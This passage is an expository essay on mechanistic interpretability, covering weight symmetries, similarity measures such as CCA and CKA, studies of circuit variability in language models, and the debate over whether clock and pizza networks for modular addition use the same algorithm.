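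Randomly chosen weights almost never make a network of this kind reducible, but training doesn't choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible solutions because they are simpler. Among ReLU networks, by contrast, a nonzero share have symmetries beyond renumbering and rescaling, according to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). For example, if u is the value of an earlier ReLU unit, it is never negative, so a later unit that computes ReLU(−u − 1) is always 0. Small changes to the later unit's weights keep it at 0 and leave the network's function unchanged. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks trained on Boolean tasks, wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly linked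 to uniqueness.

Sussmann's theorem also requires the networks to agree on all real inputs. Networks 1 and 2 agree on four inputs, and no symmetry connects them even though neither has a redundant hidden unit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a general reason why limited data do not determine the weights. If a and b are equal in every example, adding 5 to a unit's weight on a and subtracting 5 from its weight on b leaves the unit's output unchanged on every example. Claims about circuits in language models usually concern one task, such as completing names, so they rest on a very small fraction of the model's possible inputs.

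### Choosing which differences to ignore

Networks trained from different random starting weights rarely match weight for weight, even up to symmetry, so researchers often compare the values inside the networks instead. They run both networks on the same examples and record a layer's values from each network in a table with one row per example and one column per unit. A similarity measure turns the two tables into a score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes these measures by which changes to a table leave the score the same.

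One could ignore every invertible linear map, meaning any mixing of the columns that can be undone. The argument is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so its weights can undo any such mixing and keep the output the same. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores these maps. It finds the combination of units in one layer that correlates best with some combination in the other, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the squared correlations.

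Kornblith and colleagues prove that this permissiveness makes a measure useless for wide layers. Suppose two tables each have n linearly independent rows, which is possible only if each layer has at least n units. Any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps then gives both tables the same score against any third table, because some invertible map turns any n independent rows into any other n independent rows. For example, suppose that on two examples one layer has the values (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the second unit's value from the first unit's turns the first table into the second. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 units, the score would be the same for almost any pair of layers, whatever the networks had learned. Some image networks do have layers with more units than there are training examples.

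Kornblith and colleagues prefer to ignore only rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. They point out that training is sensitive to how much the values vary in each direction, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions with the most variation. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar the examples are to one another in each layer. In its linear form, with X and Y as the two tables after subtracting each column's mean, it is

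CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In their experiments CKA identified matching layers in networks with different starting weights and different widths, where earlier measures failed.

The small networks show how much depends on this choice. The scores below use the four pairs of bits as examples:

| Comparison | CCA (mean squared correlation) | Linear CKA |
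|---|---|---|
| Network 1 and Network 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 1 and Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The ReLU network and its rescaled copy | 1 | 0.82 |

The hidden layers of both networks encode XOR, as h1 − h2 in Network 1 and as h1 + h2 in Network 2. The remaining quantities, h1 + h2 in Network 1 (the number of bits that are on) and h1 − h2 in Network 2 (which equals a − b), are uncorrelated. CCA gives 0.5 because one of the two quantities matches. CKA gives a lower score because it puts more weight on quantities that vary more, and the unmatched quantities vary more than XOR does.

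In the last row, the rescaled ReLU network differs from the original only by a weight symmetry, yet CKA scores the pair below 1 because one unit's values are ten times as large. Making CKA also ignore the rescaling of single units would not fix this. As Kornblith and colleagues note, a measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units ignores every invertible linear map, so their theorem applies to it. A measure that ignored rescaling but not rotations would have to compare units one by one, which makes sense only if single units are the right variables. Choosing a measure therefore involves a view about which variables are right, even when researchers report the result as a plain number.

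### Different circuits for one copying task

Researchers often compare circuits in trained language models by the connections they contain. Makou and colleagues tested whether a difference in connections is good evidence of a difference in mechanism. Each of their prompts contains a five-token prefix, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the prefix again, after which the model must copy the target. In four conditions, all the tokens in a prompt come from a single frequency band, defined by how common the tokens are in the training data. The bands are matched for word length. A fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to how often the tokens occur. The researchers used three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

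The team found each circuit with ACDC, an automated search that tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the repeated prefix, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. Within each model, the team kept the method and its settings fixed and varied only the tokens.

The resulting circuits looked specialised. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in every model, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically distinguishable from zero. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were also consistently bigger.

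The transfer tests suggested the opposite. The team took the connections common to all five conditions, added the connections found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. Accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band the added connections came from, while adding the same number of random connections improved it very little. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. The core that recovered at least 99% in the four larger models consisted of connections found in at least three of the five conditions.

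Much of the variety came from which prompts were sampled. When the search was repeated on new samples from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the connections in the largest model turned up in all three samples, yet each circuit worked about as well on another sample as on its own. When several routes can carry the same signal, a search that removes one connection at a time keeps some routes and drops others, and tiny differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps.

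However, whole circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens scored 92% on more common ones, while circuits found with common tokens scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-token circuits contain most of what the common-token circuits use. Their second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, fits this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not systematically bigger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The added connections again transferred well, at 94% to 99%.

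The team ran its interchange interventions on the full model, not the extracted circuits. It replaced the model's internal state at the final position with the state from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The best layer for the swap was usually late, the 11th of 12 in one model and the 23rd of 24 in another. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swap is stronger evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share the steps leading to it. The bands did differ in how late the model's prediction settled, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare tokens compared with 61% to 72% for common ones.

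A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one, so the team trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on the MLPs (blocks that process each position separately) in the same layers. In those six models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when someone has deliberately trained them into a small model.

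The transfer test could still miss a small difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. An advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points did appear in all five models, but it vanished when the team set removed signals to zero. That change also left the larger models' circuits close to useless, so any difference between them would have been hard to detect. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions or between parts of a component. The evidence therefore supports a shared copying mechanism at the level of heads and layers, but doesn't settle whether there is specialisation within them.

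### Varying the method instead of the input

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts of the same model would file compatible accounts. He kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the name-completion task fixed and varied seven choices in the circuit search, including how to score connections, how to fill in removed signals and how to measure accuracy. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

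The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the model. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time.

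Circuit size accounts for much of this. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, their overlap is only 0.1%, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all pairs. Mahale recognises the problem and also reports results with size held fixed, where the statement about location alone changes in 27% of pairs, which is still too often for an audit.

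In reply to Makou and colleagues, Mahale measured whether different circuits get the same examples right, as they should if they are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because each is usually right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The pairs' kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

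By the strict standard of functional equivalence, Mahale is right, since equivalent circuits would succeed and fail on the same examples. But a kappa near zero does not show that the circuits have different mechanisms. Suppose two circuits each capture most of the same mechanism and are right 95% of the time, with their errors caused by whatever the search happened to cut. If those errors are independent, the circuits agree on 90.5% of examples and have a kappa of 0. Mahale's least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names, so they provide little evidence about how the model performs the task.

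The correction for chance also weakens one piece of evidence for the opposite conclusion. Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy on their own bands ranged from 88% to 96%, and independent errors at those rates would produce agreement of 79% to 92%. The reported agreement is therefore little evidence that the circuits behave alike on individual examples. Makou and colleagues' case depends on the transfer tests, which don't have this weakness.

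### Separate neurons with the same effect

The AI company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary for the effect, and whether other neurons could produce it. He used three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, each with only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every subset.

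Each question takes two steps. For example, a model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the values of the 12 neurons from that run into its run on the full question, and checked whether it now preferred "Simba". The preference flipped in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, and never with 12 random neurons. A few of the 12 neurons were often enough to flip it, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each did so on their own.

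A single mechanism that adds up contributions would give the same result as two mechanisms side by side. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for "Scar" by 1. If the preference starts at 4, any five neurons flip it, so two separate sets of five can each do so. If it starts at 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. Yavuz found that the sum of single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets well. He also found separate subsets more often when the initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), though he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

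His other experiment shows a limit of transfer tests. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right answer by 27%. The same neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and ten new ones. Yet giving them the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question. Successful transfer can therefore mean that a component gives general support. This seems to be true of some connections that transferred between bands in the copying task, since many involve heads that attend mostly to the start of the text and do no copying. In the two-step questions, by contrast, the same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions,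 so they are more closely tied to content.

### Whether the results conflict

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale | Yavuz (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small | Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters |
| What varied | Frequency of the tokens | Settings of the search | Which of 12 neurons to replace |
| Overlap | 37% to 76% on average between bands | 4% for the median pair | None, for some pairs in 17 of 28 cases |
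| Test of function | Whether connections help on other bands | Whether circuits are right on the same examples | Whether the model's preference flips |

The findings are compatible. A model can have one copying mechanism with several routes for its signals, a search can return a different selection of those routes each time, and a change of settings can alter the selection so much that the circuits no longer succeed on the same examples. Mahale and Makou and colleagues disagree about how to interpret this variation. Mahale treats a circuit as a claim that someone will file, so it matters to him that another analyst would file a different one. Makou and colleagues treat a circuit as a sample from a set of workable circuits, so they expect samples to vary. A direct test would vary the settings on the copying task, keep only circuits of similar size and high accuracy, and then run the transfer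 tests, but none of the three studies does this.

All three studies compare parts of a single model, so the distinction between tokens and types matters. Two sets of neurons that share no members are different tokens, but they may be tokens of the same type, as a person's two kidneys are. A difference in parts is therefore not enough to show that two mechanisms are of different types. The difference in parts is still important to anyone who wants to switch off a behaviour, because disabling one mechanism may leave another working.

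The difference in the two-rule models was convincing because connections for one rule were useless for the other, and because ablation had independently linked each rule to different components. Someone who insists on a purely structural criterion can still count every difference in wiring as a difference in mechanism, but they then have to accept that the largest Pythia model copies by a different mechanism each time the search runs on new samples from the same band.

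Matching parts don't guarantee a matching mechanism either. The first hidden unit of Network 1 and the output unit of Network 2 both have two incoming weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so each computes the OR of its inputs. In Network 1, the hidden unit detects that at least one input bit is on, and another unit rules out the case where both are. In Network 2, the output unit combines the results of two checks into the answer. The two units are the same under a criterion that compares only weights, but different under one that considers what their inputs represent.

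## Same algorithm

The OR units in Network 1 and Network 2 have matching weights but do different jobs, so a better criterion would be based on the procedure, or algorithm, that each unit contributes to. An algorithm is more specific than a function, because different algorithms can compute the same function, and less specific than a program, because different programs can implement the same algorithm.

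Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, describes four programs that sort lists. Ann and Bob each write a mergesort program, which sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them. The other two programs implement quicksort, which picks one item and divides the rest into smaller and larger ones. Ann's and Bob's programs differ in detail but express the same algorithm. All four programs compute the same function, since they return the same sorted list when given the same input.

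On this view, an algorithm is a class of equivalent programs, and someone has to specify the equivalence relation. In a trained network, the architecture and weights take the place of the program. If computer scientists agreed on a relation, interpretability researchers could use it.

### Why there is no agreed relation

The logician Richard Shore once posed the open problem of finding a precise relation that separates programs expressing the same algorithm from programs that merely compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no such relation exists.

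One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, which divides 6, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version subtracts 6 repeatedly instead, going from 21 to 15, 9 and 3. It takes more steps, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. Yet most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

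Writing both versions in a simpler language doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine (a very simple theoretical computer) that writes the number 6 as six strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program. Blass and colleagues object that the choice of language then determines the answer in advance.

Whether two programs count as using the same algorithm can also depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose we want to compute f(g(x)). We can compute all of g(x), store it and pass it to f, or we can store nothing and recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. A programmer with strict memory limits will count these as different algorithms, while one with a large computer may regard the difference as a detail.

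Even one person with one purpose may not use "same algorithm" as an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (placing one paper at a time where it belongs) and merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if all 64 papers are in a single stack. Few people would say that going from stacks of four to stacks of five changes the algorithm, but a chain of such changes leads from mergesort to insertion sort. The relation is therefore not transitive, just as "within one degree of parallel" is not transitive for lines.

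The sorting example shows that "same algorithm" is vague, as "bald" is, but vague terms still have clear cases. Mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms even if no particular stack size marks the change from one to the other. Blass and colleagues rule out a relation that is precise, matches everyone's usage and serves every purpose. Someone with one purpose can still stipulate a precise relation, though some of its boundaries will be arbitrary.

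### Choosing which steps count

In an earlier paper, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky himself had written that whether two programs are the same is "really a subjective decision". He replies to Blass and colleagues by studying all the candidate relations together. He starts with every way of swapping programs for others that compute the same function, and then permits only some of these swaps. Two programs express the same algorithm if a permitted swap turns one into the other. This gives an equivalence relation as long as undoing a permitted swap, or making one after another, is also permitted.

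If no program may be swapped for a different one, each program is its own algorithm, and if any two programs that compute the same function may be swapped, an algorithm is just a function. One could instead permit only some swaps, such as reordering two unrelated steps or merging two loops that do unrelated jobs. Yanofsky works this out for a restricted class of programs, but the idea also applies to networks, where the weight symmetries are one possible set of permitted swaps.

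*On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) takes a similar position. It starts from the claim that a family of relations captures "same algorithm" to some degree. This is weaker than the claim that a single relation captures it, which the paper calls "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis". Neither paper specifies which member of the family an interpretability researcher should use.

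The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to choose in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He wanted to know when a computer model solves a problem the same way a person does, beyond getting the same results. His answer, strong equivalence, requires that the same program can represent both processes on a machine with a specified set of basic operations. The two versions of Euclid's method are different programs on a machine that can divide in one step. On a machine that can only subtract, the division version has to perform each division as a series of subtractions, which removes most of the difference.

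Strong equivalence makes the question precise by making the answer depend on which operations are chosen as basic. Pylyshyn thought the basic operations of the human mind were for psychologists to discover. Engineers already know a neural network's arithmetic, but they can describe it in larger or smaller steps, treating one multiplication, one unit or one whole layer as a basic operation.

### Two algorithms for XOR

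If each threshold unit is a basic operation, Networks 1 and 2 follow different procedures. Network 1's hidden layer gives the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), while Network 2's does the reverse.

Relabelling the hidden states can't remove this difference, because it renames states without merging or splitting them. Network 3 merges the same two inputs as Network 1. "Merges the same inputs" is also an equivalence relation, and it doesn't require matching individual units or choosing a tolerance. But it does require choosing where in the network to compare them, since at the output all three networks merge (0, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 0) with (1, 1).

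The difference between Networks 1 and 2 disappears if we may also recode the inputs and the output. Let b′ be on exactly when b is off. Network 2's first hidden unit then fires when a and b′ are both on, and its second fires when neither is on. The network outputs 0 exactly when at least one of a and b′ is on but not both. This is Network 1's procedure with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed for b, one hidden unit and the output.

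Blass and colleagues raise the same problem with two programs, one that sorts numbers into increasing order and one that sorts them into decreasing order. One can see them as different algorithms or as one algorithm that formats its output differently. We have a good reason to forbid the recoding for the XOR networks, since both receive the same b and must give the same answer. But a researcher who compares circuits in two language models may not know in advance whether their inputs have the same meaning.

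### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about algorithms in trained networks concerns modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is how hours add on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures for this task. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With p = 12, the number 1 is at 30°, 2 is at 60°, and so on.

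The clock procedure adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which makes 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to add angles using a formula such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. Finally, each candidate answer with angle z gets the score cos(x + y − z), which is highest for the right answer.

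The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, inside the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30° on the rim. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on a single line through it. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line, and every other answer has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. The lines divide the disc into slices, which gives the procedure its name.

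To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the angle of the midpoint. Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again. A network can do this approximately without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units can compute absolute values. The score for a candidate is then about |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z). The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the score is weaker when the two numbers are far apart:

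| Pair that adds up to 2 | Angle between the numbers | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 9 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 = 8, so the pizza procedure can't distinguish these sums. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Trained networks also use several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

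The two procedures differ in the same way as the first two XOR networks. After adding its angles, the clock has the same internal state for all four pairs in the table, while the pizza's midpoints are four different points, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. This is true of the procedures as Zhong and colleagues wrote them down, but we can't tell from this which one a trained network follows.

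### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on modular addition with p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention, which multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input, so it could supply the products that the clock needs. In Model A they fixed the attention weights, which removed this source of multiplication. They concluded that Model A implements the pizza and Model B the clock.

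The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score responds to small changes in the coordinates of each of the two inputs. A pizza begins by averaging the two points, so moving either slightly has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two responses, averaged over 100 random cases. It was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

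The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the last column of the table. In a pizza, the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues divided how much this score varies among pairs with the same difference by how much it varies overall. A low value means the difference explains most of the variation. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

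They also kept one circle at a time and discarded the rest of the input coordinates. The pizza formula then accounted for more than 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the input numbers, as expected of the pizza algorithm, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention got stronger, the networks' readings shifted from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks needed stronger attention to shift. They suggest that some networks in between may use certain circles as clocks and others as pizzas. If so, there is no single answer to which algorithm such a network uses, although there may be one for each circle.

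The measurements cover only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. By the team's criterion, 34% of their one-layer transformers did so, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The team also reports other arrangements, such as lines and more complicated curves, but did not work out the procedures behind them.

The label "pizza" is also coarser than the steps above suggest. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor cos((x − y)/2) appears in any combination of the sines and cosines of two inputs that treats the inputs symmetrically, so they define a pizza by the pattern in its outputs, not by the circuit that produces it. Two networks can therefore both be pizzas without being strongly equivalent. A clock and a pizza always differ in their scores, even when they rank the same answer first. Functional equivalence alone can therefore separate them if it requires equal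 scores, but not if it requires only the same top answers.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The two had seemed to be a counterexample to many researchers' hope that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution.

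The exact theorem lets us replace a remainder problem with several smaller ones. To find 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, we can work with remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum has remainder 2 in both cases. The hours with remainder 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers equally spaced around the clock.

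This doesn't work for a prime number such as 59 or 67, which has no smaller factors. But a wave can pick out numbers that are almost equally spaced. On a circle of 66 numbers, a cosine wave with 11 peaks is exactly 1 at 0, 6, 12 and so on. On a circle of 67 numbers, the same kind of wave is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers around such peaks an approximate coset. In their account, each unit responds to one approximate coset, and the network adds up the responses for waves of several frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

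Their theory implies that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. The numbers they found in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks grew at about this rate. They could also replace units with fitted waves over a wide range of training settings without reducing accuracy. With p = 66, networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned coordinates for their inputs were an exception to the logarithmic growth, using all of the roughly p/2 possible frequencies.

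This is consistent with the claim that clocks and pizzas use different steps. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that leaves the details open, and they allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can fill it in. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of places by visiting all the nearest ones first and remains the same method however a programmer stores the list of places to visit. In an appendix, they relate their account to David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical realisation. They place the approximate remainder theorem at the level of the problem, whereas the clock and the pizza describe the procedure.

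The template is also permissive. According to a central theorem of the paper, these units respond only to approximate cosets or combinations of them, but every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, as stated in its proof. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds nothing new once a researcher knows that the units compute waves. The informative findings are that so many networks use waves and that most of them need so few frequencies.

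### A disc inside the clock model

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, argues that networks with ordinary attention do not follow the clock procedure. Zhong and colleagues could not accept this claim as easily as the first paper's.

Their argument starts from the weighted sum that each unit in the first hidden layer computes before applying ReLU. Earlier work had found that this sum is close to

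cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the unit has learned for the two inputs. If every unit has equal shifts, so that φ = ψ, the sum can be rewritten as

(cos x + cos y) cos φ − (sin x + sin y) sin φ.

The inputs then affect the layer only through the two quantities in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and their possible values fill a disc. If the shifts differ, the layer depends on four quantities, cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, whose possible values form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The clock's quantity, cos(x + y), doesn't arise in either case.

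Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested which case occurs by analysing a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and looked for the directions in which each group's values varied most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the values formed a disc. In a network that receives the two inputs' coordinates side by side, rather than mixed by attention or added together, the values formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four directions.

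The team then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers excited each unit most. If φ = ψ, a unit responds most strongly when the two numbers are equal. In networks with either ordinary or fixed attention, the strongest responses clustered around equal pairs. The distance between the distributions for these two kinds of network was about 0.02, where 0 means identical. Networks that simply add the two inputs' coordinates were about 0.1 away from either kind. All of these differences were statistically significant, so the distributions for the two kinds of attention network are nearly, but not exactly, the same.

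Calling the values a disc also requires choosing a tolerance. According to the theorem, any group of units whose shifts are not exactly equal produces a torus, and training never makes them exactly equal. The networks have discs only if one ignores the last 1% or so of the variance, which is a sensible choice.

### Networks or criteria

McCracken and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues mainly about the criterion for calling two algorithms the same. Both can accept that two networks fit the same template and that one multiplies its inputs where the other takes absolute values. They differ over whether "algorithm" should refer to the shared template or to these different operations.

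The disagreement between Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues is partly about the networks. The first layer of the published clock model carries either cos(x + y) or cos x + cos y, and fitting both formulas to its values would show which is closer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have the better evidence because they examined the layer itself, while Zhong and colleagues inferred the clock from gradients and outputs, with support from Nanda and colleagues' earlier analysis of a similar network.

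But finding a disc in both models doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Gradient symmetricity depends on how the network responds when someone moves a point slightly off its place on the circle, to a position that represents no number. Two networks can have the same values for every pair of numbers and still respond differently there. Distance irrelevance depends on the whole network's scores, which combine many groups of units, while the disc describes one group in one layer.

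The two papers seem to conflict over whether the difference between the numbers affects a clock model's output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that units in the clock model respond most strongly when the numbers are close, and they infer that its scores depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues found that a clock model's accuracy did not depend on the difference, even with only one circle left. Both findings could be right, because a score can weaken without changing the top answer. The teams also isolated parts of their networks differently, one by removing input coordinates and the other by selecting units. Applying both methods to the same model would show whether the conflict is real.

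The final step of the argument, from equivalent representations to the same algorithm, also depends on the criterion. The group's workshop abstract, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, argues that clock and pizza circuits are equivalent in topology and geometry "and are thus equivalent representations". Having the same shape is not enough for this, as the XOR networks show. Network 1's hidden layer takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and Network 2's takes (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sets are the corners of a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1, so their geometry is identical. But the right-angled corner represents the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) in Network 1, and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) in Network 2.

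The full paper avoids this problem because its formulas specify where each pair of numbers goes, as well as the overall shape. However, it has another problem with the torus network. A torus has two independent loops and a disc has none, so they differ topologically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless treat them as one universal solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. An identity criterion has to work in both directions, and this relation only works in one. Someone who knows all four quantities can calculate the two sums, but can't tell from the sums alone which number came first. Projection alone is also too easy to satisfy, because a single point is a projection of any shape.

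*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses the torus account to predict which small changes to the inputs' coordinates will make a network give a wrong answer. As predicted, efficient attacks targeted the frequencies that the network uses. This supports the general picture of waves on circles, but it does not help decide between clocks and pizzas, because both use such frequencies.

### Shuffles and cosets

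Modular addition is a special case of a broader task called group composition. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo, such as rotating a dial or shuffling a deck of cards. A network trained on this task receives two operations, a and b, and must identify the single operation ab that has the same effect as carrying out both in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all groups. It represents each operation by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix that reverses c. If c is correct, the two cancel and leave the matrix for "do nothing", which has the highest score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations,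 and multiplying them adds their angles, so the algorithm generalizes the clock procedure. Chughtai and colleagues found the matrices for a and b in their networks' input coordinates and the matrix for ab in the hidden layer.

Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman (2024) studied networks trained on permutations, which are ways of reordering a list, and described a different procedure based on cosets. For example, suppose three cards are shuffled twice. A unit receives the number i from the first shuffle, where i is the position in which that shuffle puts card 1. It receives −j from the second shuffle, which moves the card in position j to position 2. The contributions cancel exactly when i equals j, which means that the two shuffles together move card 1 to position 2. The six possible shuffles form three pairs according to where they put card 1. These pairs are cosets, and the unit responds the same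 way to both shuffles in a pair.

McCracken and colleagues think this finding refutes the claim that networks always use the matrix method, since the networks were trained under identical conditions. But the two descriptions overlap. A shuffle can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row 2, column 1 if it moves card 1 to position 2 and a 0 there if it doesn't, and likewise for every other card and position. A network with a coset unit for each card and position therefore has all the information in the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues use smaller matrices that cannot be split any further, but these are parts of the larger one. On either account, one would therefore expect to find the matrix for ab in a hidden layer.

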